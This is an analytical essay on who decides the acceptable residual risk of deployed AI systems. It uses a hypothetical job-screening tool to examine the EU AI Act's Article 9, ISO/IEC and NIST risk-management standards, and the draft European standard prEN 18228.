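# Who Sets the Acceptable Level of Residual Risk for Deployed AI Systems

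## What residual risk is, and why someone has to judge it acceptable

Residual risk is the risk that remains after the people responsible for a product have applied their safeguards. Every deployed AI system carries some, so someone has to decide whether it is small enough to accept. The laws, technical standards and company policies that govern AI differ on who that should be.

In an invented example, a company sells a tool that screens job applications, and employers use it on 100,000 applicants a year. About 20,000 of those people could do the job they applied for, and the first version of the tool wrongly rejects 3,000 of them. The company's engineers then stop the model from marking people down for career gaps, recruiters reread the borderline rejections, and the company warns employers in the manual against using the tool for kinds of work it does not suit. After these changes, the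 tool still wrongly rejects 1,000 qualified people a year.

The terms used to describe what happens to those 1,000 people come from product safety. A standard reference is Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (2014), which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) wrote for committees that draft safety standards. The Guide defines a *hazard* as a potential source of harm. The screening tool's hazards include a model that may have learned from past hiring decisions to penalize career gaps, and a database of personal details that could leak. The *harm* here is the loss of a fair chance at a job. *Risk* combines the probability of the harm with its severity. For a qualified applicant, the probability of wrongful rejection is now 1,000 in 20,000, or 5%. Severity is harder to estimate because it depends on how many employers use the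 tool. Losing one application out of thirty is a nuisance, but if most employers in a trade buy the same tool, the same person may lose all thirty. The Guide also counts the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm as part of the probability, so a right to ask for a human rereading would lower the risk even if the model's error rate stayed the same.

A *safeguard* is what the Guide calls a risk reduction measure. The Guide puts safe design first, protective devices second and information for users last, because devices can fail and people may not follow instructions. The company in the example used all three. The *residual risk* is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place, and each hazard has its own. The *overall residual risk* is all the residual risks of one system judged together. It might be unacceptable even if each residual risk is acceptable on its own, because a safeguard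 against one hazard can make another worse. For example, to check whether the tool treats disabled applicants fairly, the company may have to collect data about disability, which would make a leak more damaging.

The borrowed term "harm" fits AI badly. In Guide 51 it means injury to health, or damage to property or the environment, and a wrongful rejection is usually none of these. The EU's AI Act, the 2024 regulation that sets rules for AI systems according to their risk, keeps the older definition of risk almost word for word, as the European Commission's *Article 3* page shows. But it covers more kinds of harm. Under the text on the Commission's *Article 9* page, risk management for a high-risk system has to cover risks to health, safety "or fundamental rights". The mention of fundamental rights is what brings in the 1,000 rejected applicants, since a rejection may involve discrimination.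 Product engineers had little practice in weighing that kind of harm.

### Why measuring the risk does not settle the matter

Suppose the company's figures are perfect, although in practice they would not be, because an employer seldom learns how a rejected applicant would have done. Suppose the company also knows that it could halve the wrongful rejections, from 1,000 to 500, if recruiters reread another 15,000 applications a year. That is thirty applications for each wrongful rejection avoided, or three hours of a recruiter's time at six minutes per application. Measurement can establish how much time is needed, but better data would not settle whether three hours of work is too much to ask for one person's fair hearing.

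Guide 51 allows an evaluator to compare a product with similar products. If human recruiters used to reject 1,500 qualified people a year and the tool rejects 1,000, the tool is better than the recruiters. But the comparison makes the tool acceptable only if the old level was acceptable, and perhaps nobody ever asked whether it was.

The total can also hide what people object to. Suppose 4,000 of the 20,000 qualified applicants have a gap in their careers, and 400 of the 1,000 wrongful rejections fall on them. Their chance of wrongful rejection is 10%, against 3.75% for everyone else. Someone who could accept 1,000 errors spread evenly might well refuse this pattern. What is technically possible doesn't determine the acceptable level either. The company could eliminate wrongful rejections by letting every applicant through, but the tool would then no longer screen anyone.

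The legal scholar Fabian Teichmann reaches a similar conclusion about the Act itself in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*. Teichmann points out that the legislators set no numeric thresholds for how much residual bias or intrusion into privacy is acceptable, and that weighing an AI system's benefits against people's rights takes political and ethical judgment as well as technical analysis.

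### Whose values?

Guide 51 defines tolerable risk, which it treats as a synonym of acceptable risk, as the level of risk that is accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society". The entry *tolerable risk* (2013) in Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, takes the same wording from the Guide's 1999 edition. ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so whoever sets the tolerable level also determines what counts as safe.

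It is hard to say whose values these are. Applicants and employers both belong to society, but they would probably choose different numbers of wrongful rejections. Values also differ between countries, while ISO and IEC standards are meant for use worldwide. The Guide has no procedure, such as a survey or vote, for finding out what a society's values are. It also lists other things that can determine the tolerable level: the best balance between absolute safety and what is achievable, the demands a product has to meet, and factors such as suitability for purpose and cost effectiveness. An employer could cite cost effectiveness to defend leaving the figure at 1,000, and a rejected applicant could cite the values of society, from the same clause, to oppose it.

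In practice, under the Guide, either the standards committee assesses the risk itself, for hazards it already knows, or it leaves the assessment to whoever uses the standard, such as the manufacturer. The Guide's drafters call this choice a critical issue. Either party can at most estimate what society would accept, and may estimate in its own favour. The acceptable level also has to be judged more than once, because the Guide calls for a review when new technology or knowledge makes further improvement affordable.

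### "Judged to be acceptable"

The AI Act makes this judgment a legal duty for *high-risk* systems, which it permits but regulates closely. Teichmann lists CV-sifting software among them. Most of the duties fall on the *provider*, the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. In the example, the provider is the company selling the tool, and an employer that uses it is a *deployer*.

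Article 9(5) requires safeguards such that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". It does not specify who makes this judgment. The natural reading is that the provider does, since the judgment is part of the risk management system the provider runs. But the wording does not make the provider's judgment final, or specify what level a regulator or court should apply if it disagrees.

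Article 9 also requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", then add controls for the risks they cannot eliminate, then give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. Article 9(8) comes closest to a numerical limit by requiring testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. Someone must therefore write down, before the test, what error rate the screening tool may have, but the Act neither sets that rate nor specifies who chooses it.

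Teichmann fills this gap with a principle from safety engineering, that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. A provider would keep reducing risk until the burden of the next step was grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The principle is sensible, and it would rule out stopping at 3,000 wrongful rejections when cheap fixes were available. But someone still has to judge when a burden is grossly disproportionate. Three hours of a recruiter's time per applicant might seem disproportionate to the employer and modest to the applicant.

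The omission matters more because Article 9 is a significant provision. Schuett (2022), in *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, analysed the draft law and described the article as a backup. The Act has separate requirements on matters such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy, but its design assumes that some risk will remain, and Article 9 is meant to address it. The dispute over how legislators settled on the final wording is covered under the case for public authorities.

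### How EU product law fills in the details

It is normal for an EU statute to leave such things open. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission explained that since 1985 legislators have confined much product law to "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards. The Commission asks the European standards organisations to write these standards. Two of the organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, in 2021. Its experts join through their national standards bodies. A standard written at the Commission's request to support an EU law is a *harmonised standard*. Once it is finished, the Commission reviews it and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

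Citation gives the standard its legal force. If a provider follows a cited standard, authorities presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This is called a *presumption of conformity*. The standard remains voluntary, but the European Commission's public guidance describes the effect as a shift in the burden of proof, because authorities must now show that the system does not conform. The presumption holds only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements", according to the wording reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*.

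This division of labour works best when the detail is technical, like the braking distance of a machine. The Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in ten areas, including risk management. A risk management standard can hardly avoid the question that Article 9(5) leaves open, and the current European draft lets the provider set the acceptable level of risk through a fixed process. So a choice about how many people a machine may wrongly turn away passes to a standards committee. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission called standardisation "a private, independently operating activity, market driven and consensus-based".

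The Commission keeps some control. Its officials attend JTC 21's meetings as observers without a vote, and it can refuse to cite a standard that falls short of the law. After citation, the European Parliament or a member state can still object. But the Commission told the Ombudsman that it may not interfere with a standard's technical content if the standard followed the proper procedure and meets the essential requirements. Where the law requires only that somebody judge the risk acceptable, it gives reviewers no level of risk to compare the standard with.

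### When the rules apply

None of this binds the maker of a screening tool yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU's legislators postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), and gave as reasons the late arrival of standards and guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. There are now two dates:

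- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. These include employment, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes, so this is the date for the screening tool.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that the EU safety laws listed in Annex I already regulate, such as medical devices.

Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules take effect are exempt until their design changes significantly. This would include the company's tool if it were first sold in November 2027. Providers and deployers of systems meant for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

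The European Parliament and Council also indicate in the amendment that, among Annex III systems, only biometric ones currently need an outside assessor. The maker of the screening tool will therefore check its own compliance before sale, and a public authority might not examine the figure of 1,000 until the tool is already in use. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, complained in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that Brussels had only given itself more time. She is right about residual risk, at least, because the legislators amended the Act without changing the wording of Article 9(5).

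### The candidates and the disputes

The company, a public authority or the people affected could judge whether the residual risk is acceptable. The company knows the system best and can act fastest. It would write its own *risk acceptability criteria*, the rules by which an organisation decides whether a residual risk is acceptable, but it also earns the revenue and pays for the safeguards. A public authority, whether a legislature or a regulator, answers to people beyond the company's customers but usually knows less about the system. The people affected, in this case the applicants, bear the harm, but under most present arrangements nobody asks them. These groups can also share the work. For example, under the EU's Code of Practice for the most capable general-purpose models, a company may propose a level and a regulator check it.

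Much of their disagreement is about three points. The first is who sits on the standards committees, if those committees are going to fill in what the statute leaves out. Critics say large companies have too many of the seats. The second is whether the acceptable level can be a number. A *numeric threshold* for the screening tool might be that it wrongly rejects no more than 2% of qualified applicants. A *procedural threshold* would require the company to follow certain steps to reach and record a judgment, but would not state a level, so a company could meet it with a rate of 2% or 20%. The third is whether a company will keep to a level that it set and is free to change. A provider that promised to stay under 1,000 wrongful rejections may reconsider when a rival releases a cheaper tool that makes 1,500.

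## International standards that leave the level to each organisation

The main international standards for managing AI risk let the organisation that builds or uses a system decide how much risk is acceptable. ISO 31000 is ISO's guideline on managing risk of any kind, and ISO/IEC 23894 adapts it to AI. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation runs its AI work, and an auditor can certify compliance. In the United States, a government agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), publishes the AI Risk Management Framework, which has a similar role. All four are voluntary, and none sets an acceptable level of risk.

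### The case for leaving it open

Uses of AI may differ too much for one level of acceptable risk to fit them all. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), the framework's chapter on tolerance, describes the acceptable level as "highly contextual and application and use-case specific". An error rate of 5% may be harmless in a tool that recommends songs but intolerable in one that calculates insulin doses. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), the full title of 42001, has an equally wide scope and applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI, "regardless of size, type and nature".

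An organisation also knows its own situation better than a standards committee, which can't tell, for example, how many borderline applications an employer's recruiters have time to reread. With AI, though, this knowledge is often split between two organisations. NIST points out that developers often don't know how customers will use a system, and that deployers may not notice that their use carries risks the developer never considered. The maker of the screening tool knows the model and can change it, while the employer knows the applicants, so knowledge alone isn't enough to decide which of them should set the level.

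Countries also differ, so a single worldwide limit on wrongful rejections would have to suit both those with strict discrimination law and those with hardly any. Under 42001 an organisation has to consider its outside circumstances, and ISO/IEC suggest that these can include the law, regulators' decisions and "culture, traditions, values, norms and ethics". But the same list includes the competitive landscape, so a company may also consider what its rivals do.

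These reasons count against a single level for all AI everywhere, but a regulator or trade body could still set a level for one use in one country, so organisations don't necessarily have to choose their own. NIST allows for this by telling organisations to follow existing rules on risk tolerance where a law, sector or profession has them, and to "define reasonable risk tolerance" themselves where no guidelines exist.

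### ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894

ISO 31000:2018 defines risk management as "coordinated activities to direct and control an organization with regard to risk", as quoted by NIST. Under the guideline, an organisation should specify how much and what kind of risk it may take in relation to its objectives. It should then define *risk criteria*, including risk acceptability criteria, for judging how much a particular risk matters, taking into account its obligations and the views of stakeholders.

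ISO Guide 73, a vocabulary of risk terms, defines *risk appetite* as the amount and type of risk that an organisation is willing to pursue or retain. The term suits a bank, which risks bad loans because lending is profitable and loses its own money if borrowers default. It suits the screening tool less well, because the company would be accepting a risk that other people wrongly lose a chance at a job. ISO 31000 ties the tolerable level of risk mainly to the organisation's objectives, whereas Guide 51, the product safety guide, ties it to the values of society.

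ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 23894, their guidance on AI risk management, in 2023, and CEN and CENELEC adopted it as a European standard the next year. Organisations can customise the guidance to their own context, according to the summary in VDE Verlag's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023* (2023). In the process outlined in iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024), an organisation defines its risk criteria before it assesses risks, so it should know how much risk it will accept before it sees the results.

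Much of what ISO/IEC 23894 adds is a list of things to consider. The American National Standards Institute's article *ISO/IEC 23894:2023* includes fairness, privacy and safety among the objectives an organisation should take into account. The law firm Michalsons highlights the effects of AI on an organisation's culture and on its ability to meet its contracts. A company that treats fairness as an objective would count its wrongful rejections as a risk, while one that cares mainly about its contracts might count only those that lead an employer to complain. Both could say that they had followed 23894, because it offers guidance and sets no requirements.

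### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and IEC published in December 2023, sets requirements. Their joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42, in which national standards bodies take part, prepared the standard.

An organisation that adopts 42001 must identify its relevant *interested parties*. The term covers anyone a decision affects, including rejected applicants. The organisation then determines what these parties require and "which of these requirements will be addressed". The maker of the screening tool could therefore record that applicants want a human to reread every rejection, and decide not to offer this.

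It also needs risk criteria. The consultancy Tech Jack Solutions places this duty in clause 6.1.1 and describes the criteria as rules for deciding which risks are acceptable and which need action. The compliance vendor Speeki explains that the organisation's own risk appetite and tolerance determine the criteria, and that the method may be qualitative or quantitative if it is consistent and documented. "The tool wrongly rejects at most 2% of qualified applicants" would qualify, and apparently so would a scale from "rare" to "frequent".

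The organisation then assesses its risks against the criteria and chooses safeguards. According to the consultancy Elevate Consult, clause 6.1.3 requires it to get management's approval for how it will handle the most important risks. The final draft, which ISO/IEC put to a vote in October 2023, requires top management to establish an AI policy "appropriate to the purpose of the organization" and assign responsibility for the system. So the people who approve a 5% rate of wrongful rejection work for the company that sells the tool, and they don't need an outsider's agreement.

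### What a certificate covers

According to the assessment firm Schellman, an organisation seeking certification must document and carry out a process that estimates the likelihood and impact of its AI risks and compares them with its own criteria. An auditor can ask to see the criteria, look for evidence that someone applied them to the screening tool, and confirm that management approved the result, but these checks do not establish whether the criteria are strict enough.

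Suppose one company sets a limit of 2% for wrongful rejections of qualified applicants, measures 3%, and sells its tool without doing anything about the difference. An auditor should report that the company has broken its own rule. A competitor sets a limit of 20%, measures 15%, and approves its tool. The competitor passes this part of the audit, although its tool wrongly rejects five times as large a share of qualified applicants. The auditor could object if the 20% limit broke a law, because the AI policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements. But Article 9 of the AI Act, for example, sets no error rate.

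A certificate also covers an organisation's management system rather than a particular product. The organisation sets the scope of that system itself, and it may include several tools. Certification still has some value, since a company that has written down its limit will find it harder to move the limit after a bad test, and the records should show who approved what. But the certificate doesn't show how often the tool turns away good candidates, so an employer who wants to know has to ask for the criteria and the test results.

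### The NIST framework

NIST's framework, released in January 2023, "does not prescribe risk tolerance". It defines risk tolerance as the readiness of an organisation, or of another party involved with an AI system, to bear risk to achieve its objectives. Under NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), an organisation should determine and document its tolerance, show that residual risk does not exceed it, and decide whether to go ahead with the system. Its executives should take responsibility for these decisions.

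NIST sets one limit, which is that development and deployment should stop when a system presents unacceptable risk. Its examples are severe harms that are already occurring and catastrophic risks. A company could easily conclude that a 5% rate of wrongful rejection fits neither description.

The definition of tolerance works best when the organisation bears the risk itself. NIST recognises that it often doesn't, writing that residual risk "directly impacts end users or affected individuals and communities". Yet under the Core, organisations should document only the residual risks to "downstream acquirers of AI systems and end users". For the screening tool, those are the employers and their recruiters, not the applicants. Organisations should also consult affected communities when assessing a system, but only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". A company that tolerates many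 wrongful rejections therefore has less reason to ask applicants about them.

NIST concedes that a risk management framework may not yet be usable for AI risks whose tolerances nobody knows how to specify. NAIAC (2023), a committee that advised the White House on AI, recommended that federal agencies try out NIST's framework. It noted that the framework left risk tolerance open and that the federal government would need to define that tolerance.

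NIST is revising its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). According to a notice in the document, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. These deletions need not affect the passage on risk tolerance, but they could remove the recommendation that a diverse team inform decisions about risk, one of the few parts of the framework that bring more people into those decisions.

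### Risk to the organisation or risk to people

The main objection to the international standards came in 2024 from researchers at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, which they wrote in their own name, argues that these standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas the Act requires protection for people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A company can manage risks to its own objectives well and still manage risks to people badly.

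The definitions support them. In the AI Act and Guide 51, risk always means a risk of harm. In 42001, risk is the "effect of uncertainty", and an effect is a deviation from what the organisation expected, whether good or bad. If the screening tool saves recruiters more time than planned, that is also an effect. Read literally, the definition implies that a company that expects 1,000 wrongful rejections and gets exactly 1,000 has seen no deviation. Few risk managers would read it that way, and ISO/IEC add in a note that people often express risk as a combination of consequences and likelihood. Still, a company that looks for deviations from its plans may miss a harm it already expected.

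Some evidence suggests that organisations think first of themselves. The AI Standards Hub reports that they worry about who owns data and about staff typing commercially sensitive material into ChatGPT. In October 2026 NIST invited comments on draft guidance for technology risk in general, separate from its AI framework. According to NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), the guidance is meant to help organisations express such risks in "financial, mission, and reputational terms" so that executives can compare them with other business risks. Wrongly rejecting an applicant may do the company no harm in those terms unless the applicant sues or goes to the press.

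ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an impact assessment, separate from the ordinary risk assessment in clause 6.1.2, in which the organisation has to identify, evaluate and address the effects of its AI on individuals and societies. The software vendor ISMS.online warns that companies often confuse the two, and describes the risk assessment as focused on the organisation itself. Cyberday, another vendor, reads clause 6.1.2 as also covering consequences for individuals and society. Both readings may be partly right. In Cyberday's account, the organisation first looks for threats and opportunities that could affect its AI goals, then analyses the consequences for itself, individuals and society. Since the organisation sets those goals, it has a large say in which harms it analyses.

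The objection is therefore strongest when it concerns the weight given to applicants' interests. The company's documents should mention applicants, but the company decides how many wrongful rejections justify another hour of a recruiter's time. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) raised a similar problem in its comments on NIST's draft framework of August 2022, asking NIST to address the competing incentives of profit-seeking organisations and of societies in which risk tolerance varies.

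### The Commission's assessment of ISO/IEC 42001

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. ISO/IEC 42001 was an obvious candidate to support this requirement, since it was already published and covers AI management. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission said it had assessed the standard and found it unsuitable, citing "foundational differences" in how 42001 and the Act understand risk and in the overall objectives of their management systems. The JRC researchers agreed that the aims didn't match, but thought a new European standard could reuse some clauses.

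SC 42 wrote 42001 to help an organisation handle AI responsibly "in pursuing its objectives" and meet its obligations, not as product-safety law, and the standard came out before the EU had adopted the Act. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (February 2026) reported that CEN and CENELEC were considering 42001 for adoption as a European standard, but did not intend to give it a legal role by having it harmonised under the Act. JTC 21 is writing a different standard, prEN 18286, for Article 17. That draft failed to win enough votes at its public enquiry in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments.

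This is a fair defence of the standard, but it does not justify a company offering its certificate as proof that the risk to applicants is acceptable. Buyers may now be more likely to accept the certificate as proof, because the standard has a 2026 European edition whose number begins with "EN", as a harmonised standard's would. That edition uses the 2023 ISO text, as the Slovenian version listed in iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2026) shows, and following it creates no presumption of conformity.

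The Commission objected to how ISO/IEC 42001 understands risk, not to the fact that it lets organisations set their own acceptable level. According to iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, JTC 21's draft risk management standard, prEN 18228, also lets providers choose the level, but requires them to write down objective criteria for the risks they accept.

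## The draft European standard that lets the provider set the level by a fixed process

JTC 21 wrote the draft European standard prEN 18228, *AI Risk Management*, to support Article 9 of the AI Act. The draft avoids the fault that the Commission found in ISO/IEC 42001, because it covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights rather than risks to organisations. But according to its scope, in the public sample on the iTeh Standards website, the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It therefore sets a procedural threshold, and the provider makes the decision that Article 9(5) leaves open.

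JTC 21 had planned to give providers more help. In February 2026, ETUC still described the draft as containing methods for determining whether a provider's safeguards achieve an acceptable level of risk. JTC 21 was then seeking approval for a revised scope, and the May 2026 scope no longer mentions such methods. An earlier proposal, on the website of the British standards body BSI, included checklists of AI risk sources, harms and countermeasures as an overview of the state of the art. Judging by its title, Annex A of the current draft has examples of hazards and harms but not of countermeasures.

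### The steps

The free sample stops partway through the definitions in clause 3, so readers who haven't bought the draft can see only the titles of clauses 4 to 12 and the annexes. DIN's *Risikomanagement für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the contents list of the German edition, adds a few more detailed titles. DIN, the German standards body, sells the full text for at least 173.40 euros.

The titles do show the order of work. For the company that makes the screening tool, it would go roughly like this:

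1. Management adopts a policy for establishing the risk acceptability criteria (clause 4.2.2). The policy might tell staff to compare the tool with its rivals and to look separately at applicants with career gaps.
2. The company turns the policy into criteria (4.4). It needs criteria for the residual risk from each hazard, such as a cap on wrongful rejections, and criteria for the overall residual risk. Clause 4.4.2 also covers updating them.
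3. It writes a risk management plan (4.5) and keeps a risk management file (4.6), which holds the records that the process produces.
4. It analyses the risks (6), including those from misuse that it could reasonably foresee. An employer might use a tool built for office jobs to hire drivers, for example.
5. It evaluates the risks (7) and tests the tool (8), possibly with real applicants.
6. It applies safeguards in a set order of preference (9.1), evaluates the residual risk (9.3) and checks that it has dealt with every hazard (9.4).
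7. It evaluates the overall residual risk (10), reviews the whole process (11) and collects information after the tool goes on sale (12).

According to the public introduction, the provider "makes evaluations of the acceptability of the residual risks". The same company therefore writes the criteria at step 2 and applies them at steps 5 to 7.

Clause 4.4 takes up about four of the draft's 71 pages. Annex C covers fundamental rights, and Annex D, about a page long, covers objective evidence for the criteria. Both annexes are "informative", so they give guidance but set no requirements. JTC 21 defines objective evidence as data that support the existence or truth of something. Such data could show how often human recruiters or a rival tool wrongly reject people, but not what rate is acceptable.

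### A model from medical devices

The sequence closely follows ISO 14971, the international risk management standard for medical devices. JTC 21 took its definition of the risk management file from ISO 14971, and the draft's sentence about acceptable risk levels matches one in the scope of that standard, with "providers" in place of "manufacturers". Under ISO 14971, the maker of an insulin pump decides how often it will accept a dosing error of a given severity, records that limit under a policy set by top management, and tests the pump against the limit.

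Medical device makers have worked this way for many years, so the process is at least workable. But job screening lacks some of what makes the process tolerable in medicine.

Under ISO 14971, a medical device manufacturer may accept a residual risk that fails its criteria if further reduction isn't practicable and evidence shows that the medical benefits outweigh the risk. The patient who bears the risk of a device such as an insulin pump also gets the benefit. No clause title in prEN 18228 mentions benefits. That may be appropriate, because the employer gets most of the benefit of a tool that screens job applicants, and the time it saves recruiters doesn't compensate an applicant who is wrongly rejected.

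Medicine also has more outside checks. An independent body examines the riskier devices before sale, whereas the maker of a screening tool will assess its own compliance. A patient or doctor will often notice when a pump gives the wrong dose, but a wrongly rejected applicant usually doesn't learn that the tool made a mistake. The company may therefore collect little evidence after the sale that it should tighten its criteria.

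### As far as possible, or as far as is reasonable

Even in medicine, the EU has been uneasy about how much ISO 14971 leaves to manufacturers. The 2012 European edition included annexes listing where the standard departed from the EU's medical device directives. Two of the differences were the manufacturer's freedom to decide which risks were acceptable and how far it had to reduce them. The standard referred to reducing risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", which allows for cost, while the directives required reduction "as far as possible", which, according to the annexes, did not allow for cost. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices keeps "as far as possible" but explains that a manufacturer need not reduce a risk if doing so would worsen the balance of benefit and risk.

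The two rules can require very different amounts of work. Suppose that recruiters reread the applications that the screening tool rejected, starting with the most doubtful rejections. The first 10,000 rereadings find 500 qualified people, and the next 10,000 find only 20. At six minutes per application, that is two hours of work per qualified person in the first batch and fifty hours in the second. A rule of reducing risk as far as possible requires both batches. Under a rule of reasonable practicability, the employer would clearly have to do the first batch but could argue that the second is grossly disproportionate.

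The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act included the test "as far as possible". In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, the legal scholars Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) argued that this test was unworkable, especially on a narrow reading, and would produce neither a proportionate burden nor trustworthy AI. They preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which introduced reasonableness and cost-benefit analysis and were more open about the value judgments involved. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they draw on negligence law, in which courts have long had to decide when a risk is unacceptable. A developer following their approach could ask whether a safeguard is worth its cost, whether it spoils the system's benefits, and whether the risk is large enough to justify spending part of a limited safety budget on it.

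They are right that "as far as possible" can't be taken literally, because only a tool that rejects nobody would meet it. The weakness of a reasonableness test is that the provider weighs its own costs, which it knows precisely, against the harm of a wrongful rejection, which falls on someone else and is hard to price. In a negligence case, a judge hears both sides, usually after somebody has been harmed. Under prEN 18228, the provider would weigh them alone, before the sale.

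Legislators adopted the wording "in as far as technically feasible" for risk reduction, but this doesn't settle the dispute. The wording appears to leave no room for cost, yet Teichmann still reads reasonable practicability into the Act. The introduction to prEN 18228 uses neither phrase. Instead, the provider is to take into account the "generally acknowledged state of the art" when deciding whether a system is suitable for sale.

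### The drafters' case

There are good reasons to leave out levels. Like the international standards, prEN 18228 has to cover uses too varied for a single figure, from screening tools to software that helps run a power grid, and hundreds of separate figures would have taken years to negotiate. According to the introduction, other standards or regulations can require specific methods for particular systems. A stricter rule for hiring tools could therefore supplement the general process, but someone would still have to write it.

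The process also creates records that outsiders can use. If an authority investigates the screening tool, the risk management file should contain the limit, the reasons for it and the test results. A draft companion standard, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), would have the provider assign the approval of safeguards to a specific role. The provider would also document its quality management system for auditors and let authorities see that documentation. An official could then ask a named manager why the company chose 2% and what it knew at the time.

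Finally, a limit written into a standard can fall behind the state of the art. One that looked strict in 2026 might be easy to meet by 2029, but it would stay in the standard until a committee revised it. Under prEN 18228, a provider that kept its old limit while the rest of the market improved would have to explain why.

This last argument depends on what counts as the state of the art. JTC 21 defines it as a developed stage of technical capability, meaning what people in the field generally accept as good practice, which need not include the latest research. Under this definition, a provider doesn't have to adopt every experimental technique. The definition also ties the acceptable level of risk to what the industry already does. If every screening tool on the market wrongly rejects 2,000 people a year, a tool that does the same arguably meets the standard of good practice.

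### Two providers, two levels

Two hypothetical companies each have a tool that screens 100,000 applicants a year, of whom 20,000 could do the job. The first company limits wrongful rejections to 0.5% of applicants, or 500 people, and the second to 2%, or 2,000 people. Each company tests its tool, finds that the rate of wrongful rejections is just under its own limit, and files the result.

The percentages look small partly because the companies divide by all applicants, although only qualified applicants can be wrongly rejected. As shares of the 20,000 qualified applicants, the limits are 2.5% and 10%. The draft does not specify which group a provider should divide by, so the second company can truthfully advertise 2%.

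The draft's requirement for "objective" criteria probably wouldn't stop it. A limit of 2% is as objective as one of 0.5%, in the sense that anyone with the test data can check whether the tool meets it.

The state of the art is a better candidate. Once the first company's tool is on sale, an authority could point out that an error rate of 0.5% is achievable and ask the second company why it settled for four times as many errors. The second company could answer that one rival's result is not yet generally accepted practice, or that its own tool screens for harder jobs. The authority would also have to know the first company's error rate, which that company may have no reason to publish. And a provider only has to take the state of the art into account, not match it.

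The order of the steps might even help the second company. Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer that finds a risk acceptable at the first evaluation doesn't have to apply safeguards to it. If prEN 18228 works the same way, a loose limit would let the company skip cheap improvements as well as sell a worse tool. That would be hard to reconcile with Article 9, which requires providers to reduce risks as far as technically feasible. The text of clauses 7 and 9 therefore matters, and JTC 21 could prevent this by requiring feasible safeguards even where a risk already meets the criteria.

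JTC 21 also kept Guide 51's definition of acceptable risk, which refers to the values of society, but applicants and the company can each claim that those values support their side. The draft defines consultation as seeking views before a decision. A note describes it as useful when a provider defines its criteria, but the provider still decides.

Discrimination law, which is outside the draft, sets the firmest limit. If most of the 2,000 were women returning from parental leave, a court could find the tool unlawful whatever the company's criteria allowed. But discrimination law mainly covers how errors fall on different groups. If the 2,000 errors were spread evenly across groups, the company might not break it, even though 1,500 more people a year would lose a fair chance than with the first company's tool.

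So unless clause 4.4 ties the criteria to something firmer, the second company could probably follow the draft and keep its limit, and it might gain legal protection by doing so. Annex ZA links the draft's clauses to the requirements of the AI Act. If the Commission cites the standard and accepts that it covers Article 9(5), authorities will have to presume that the company judged its residual risk properly, and an official who thinks 2,000 is too many will have to prove that it did not.

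### Why interference with a right fits badly into the formula

JTC 21 added "interference with fundamental rights" to Guide 51's definition of harm, so the draft can cover an unfair rejection that injures nobody. But JTC 21 kept the Guide's formula for risk, probability combined with severity, which works less well for rights.

An interference needn't have consequences, but severity is defined by the possible consequences of a hazard. A note in the draft says an interference "does not require any material or immaterial detriment whatsoever", and gives the example of someone who accesses a person's private information without consent. Suppose the screening tool lets a recruiter see an applicant's medical history, and the recruiter ignores it and hires her. The company might put the severity, and therefore the risk, close to zero, although it has plainly interfered with her privacy.

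The draft also distinguishes *absolute rights*, which nobody may limit in any circumstances, from *qualified rights*, which the law permits limiting under certain conditions. The ban on torture is the standard example of an absolute right. A formula that combines probability and severity lets a low probability offset a terrible outcome, but the law doesn't allow this for an absolute right. A provider still has to judge how likely the harm is, because it can't promise a probability of exactly zero, but it can't treat a small number of violations as permissible because they are rare.

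Most of the rights that a screening tool affects are qualified, meaning that interference with them is lawful if it is justified. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a limit on a right must have a basis in law and a legitimate aim, and must be necessary and proportionate. If the tool marks down people with career gaps, and most of those people are women, a court would consider whether the employer had a good reason and whether a less harmful method would have worked. Cutting the number of women affected from 400 to 200 helps the 200 who now get an interview, but it doesn't settle either question, and the other 200 have the same complaint as before.

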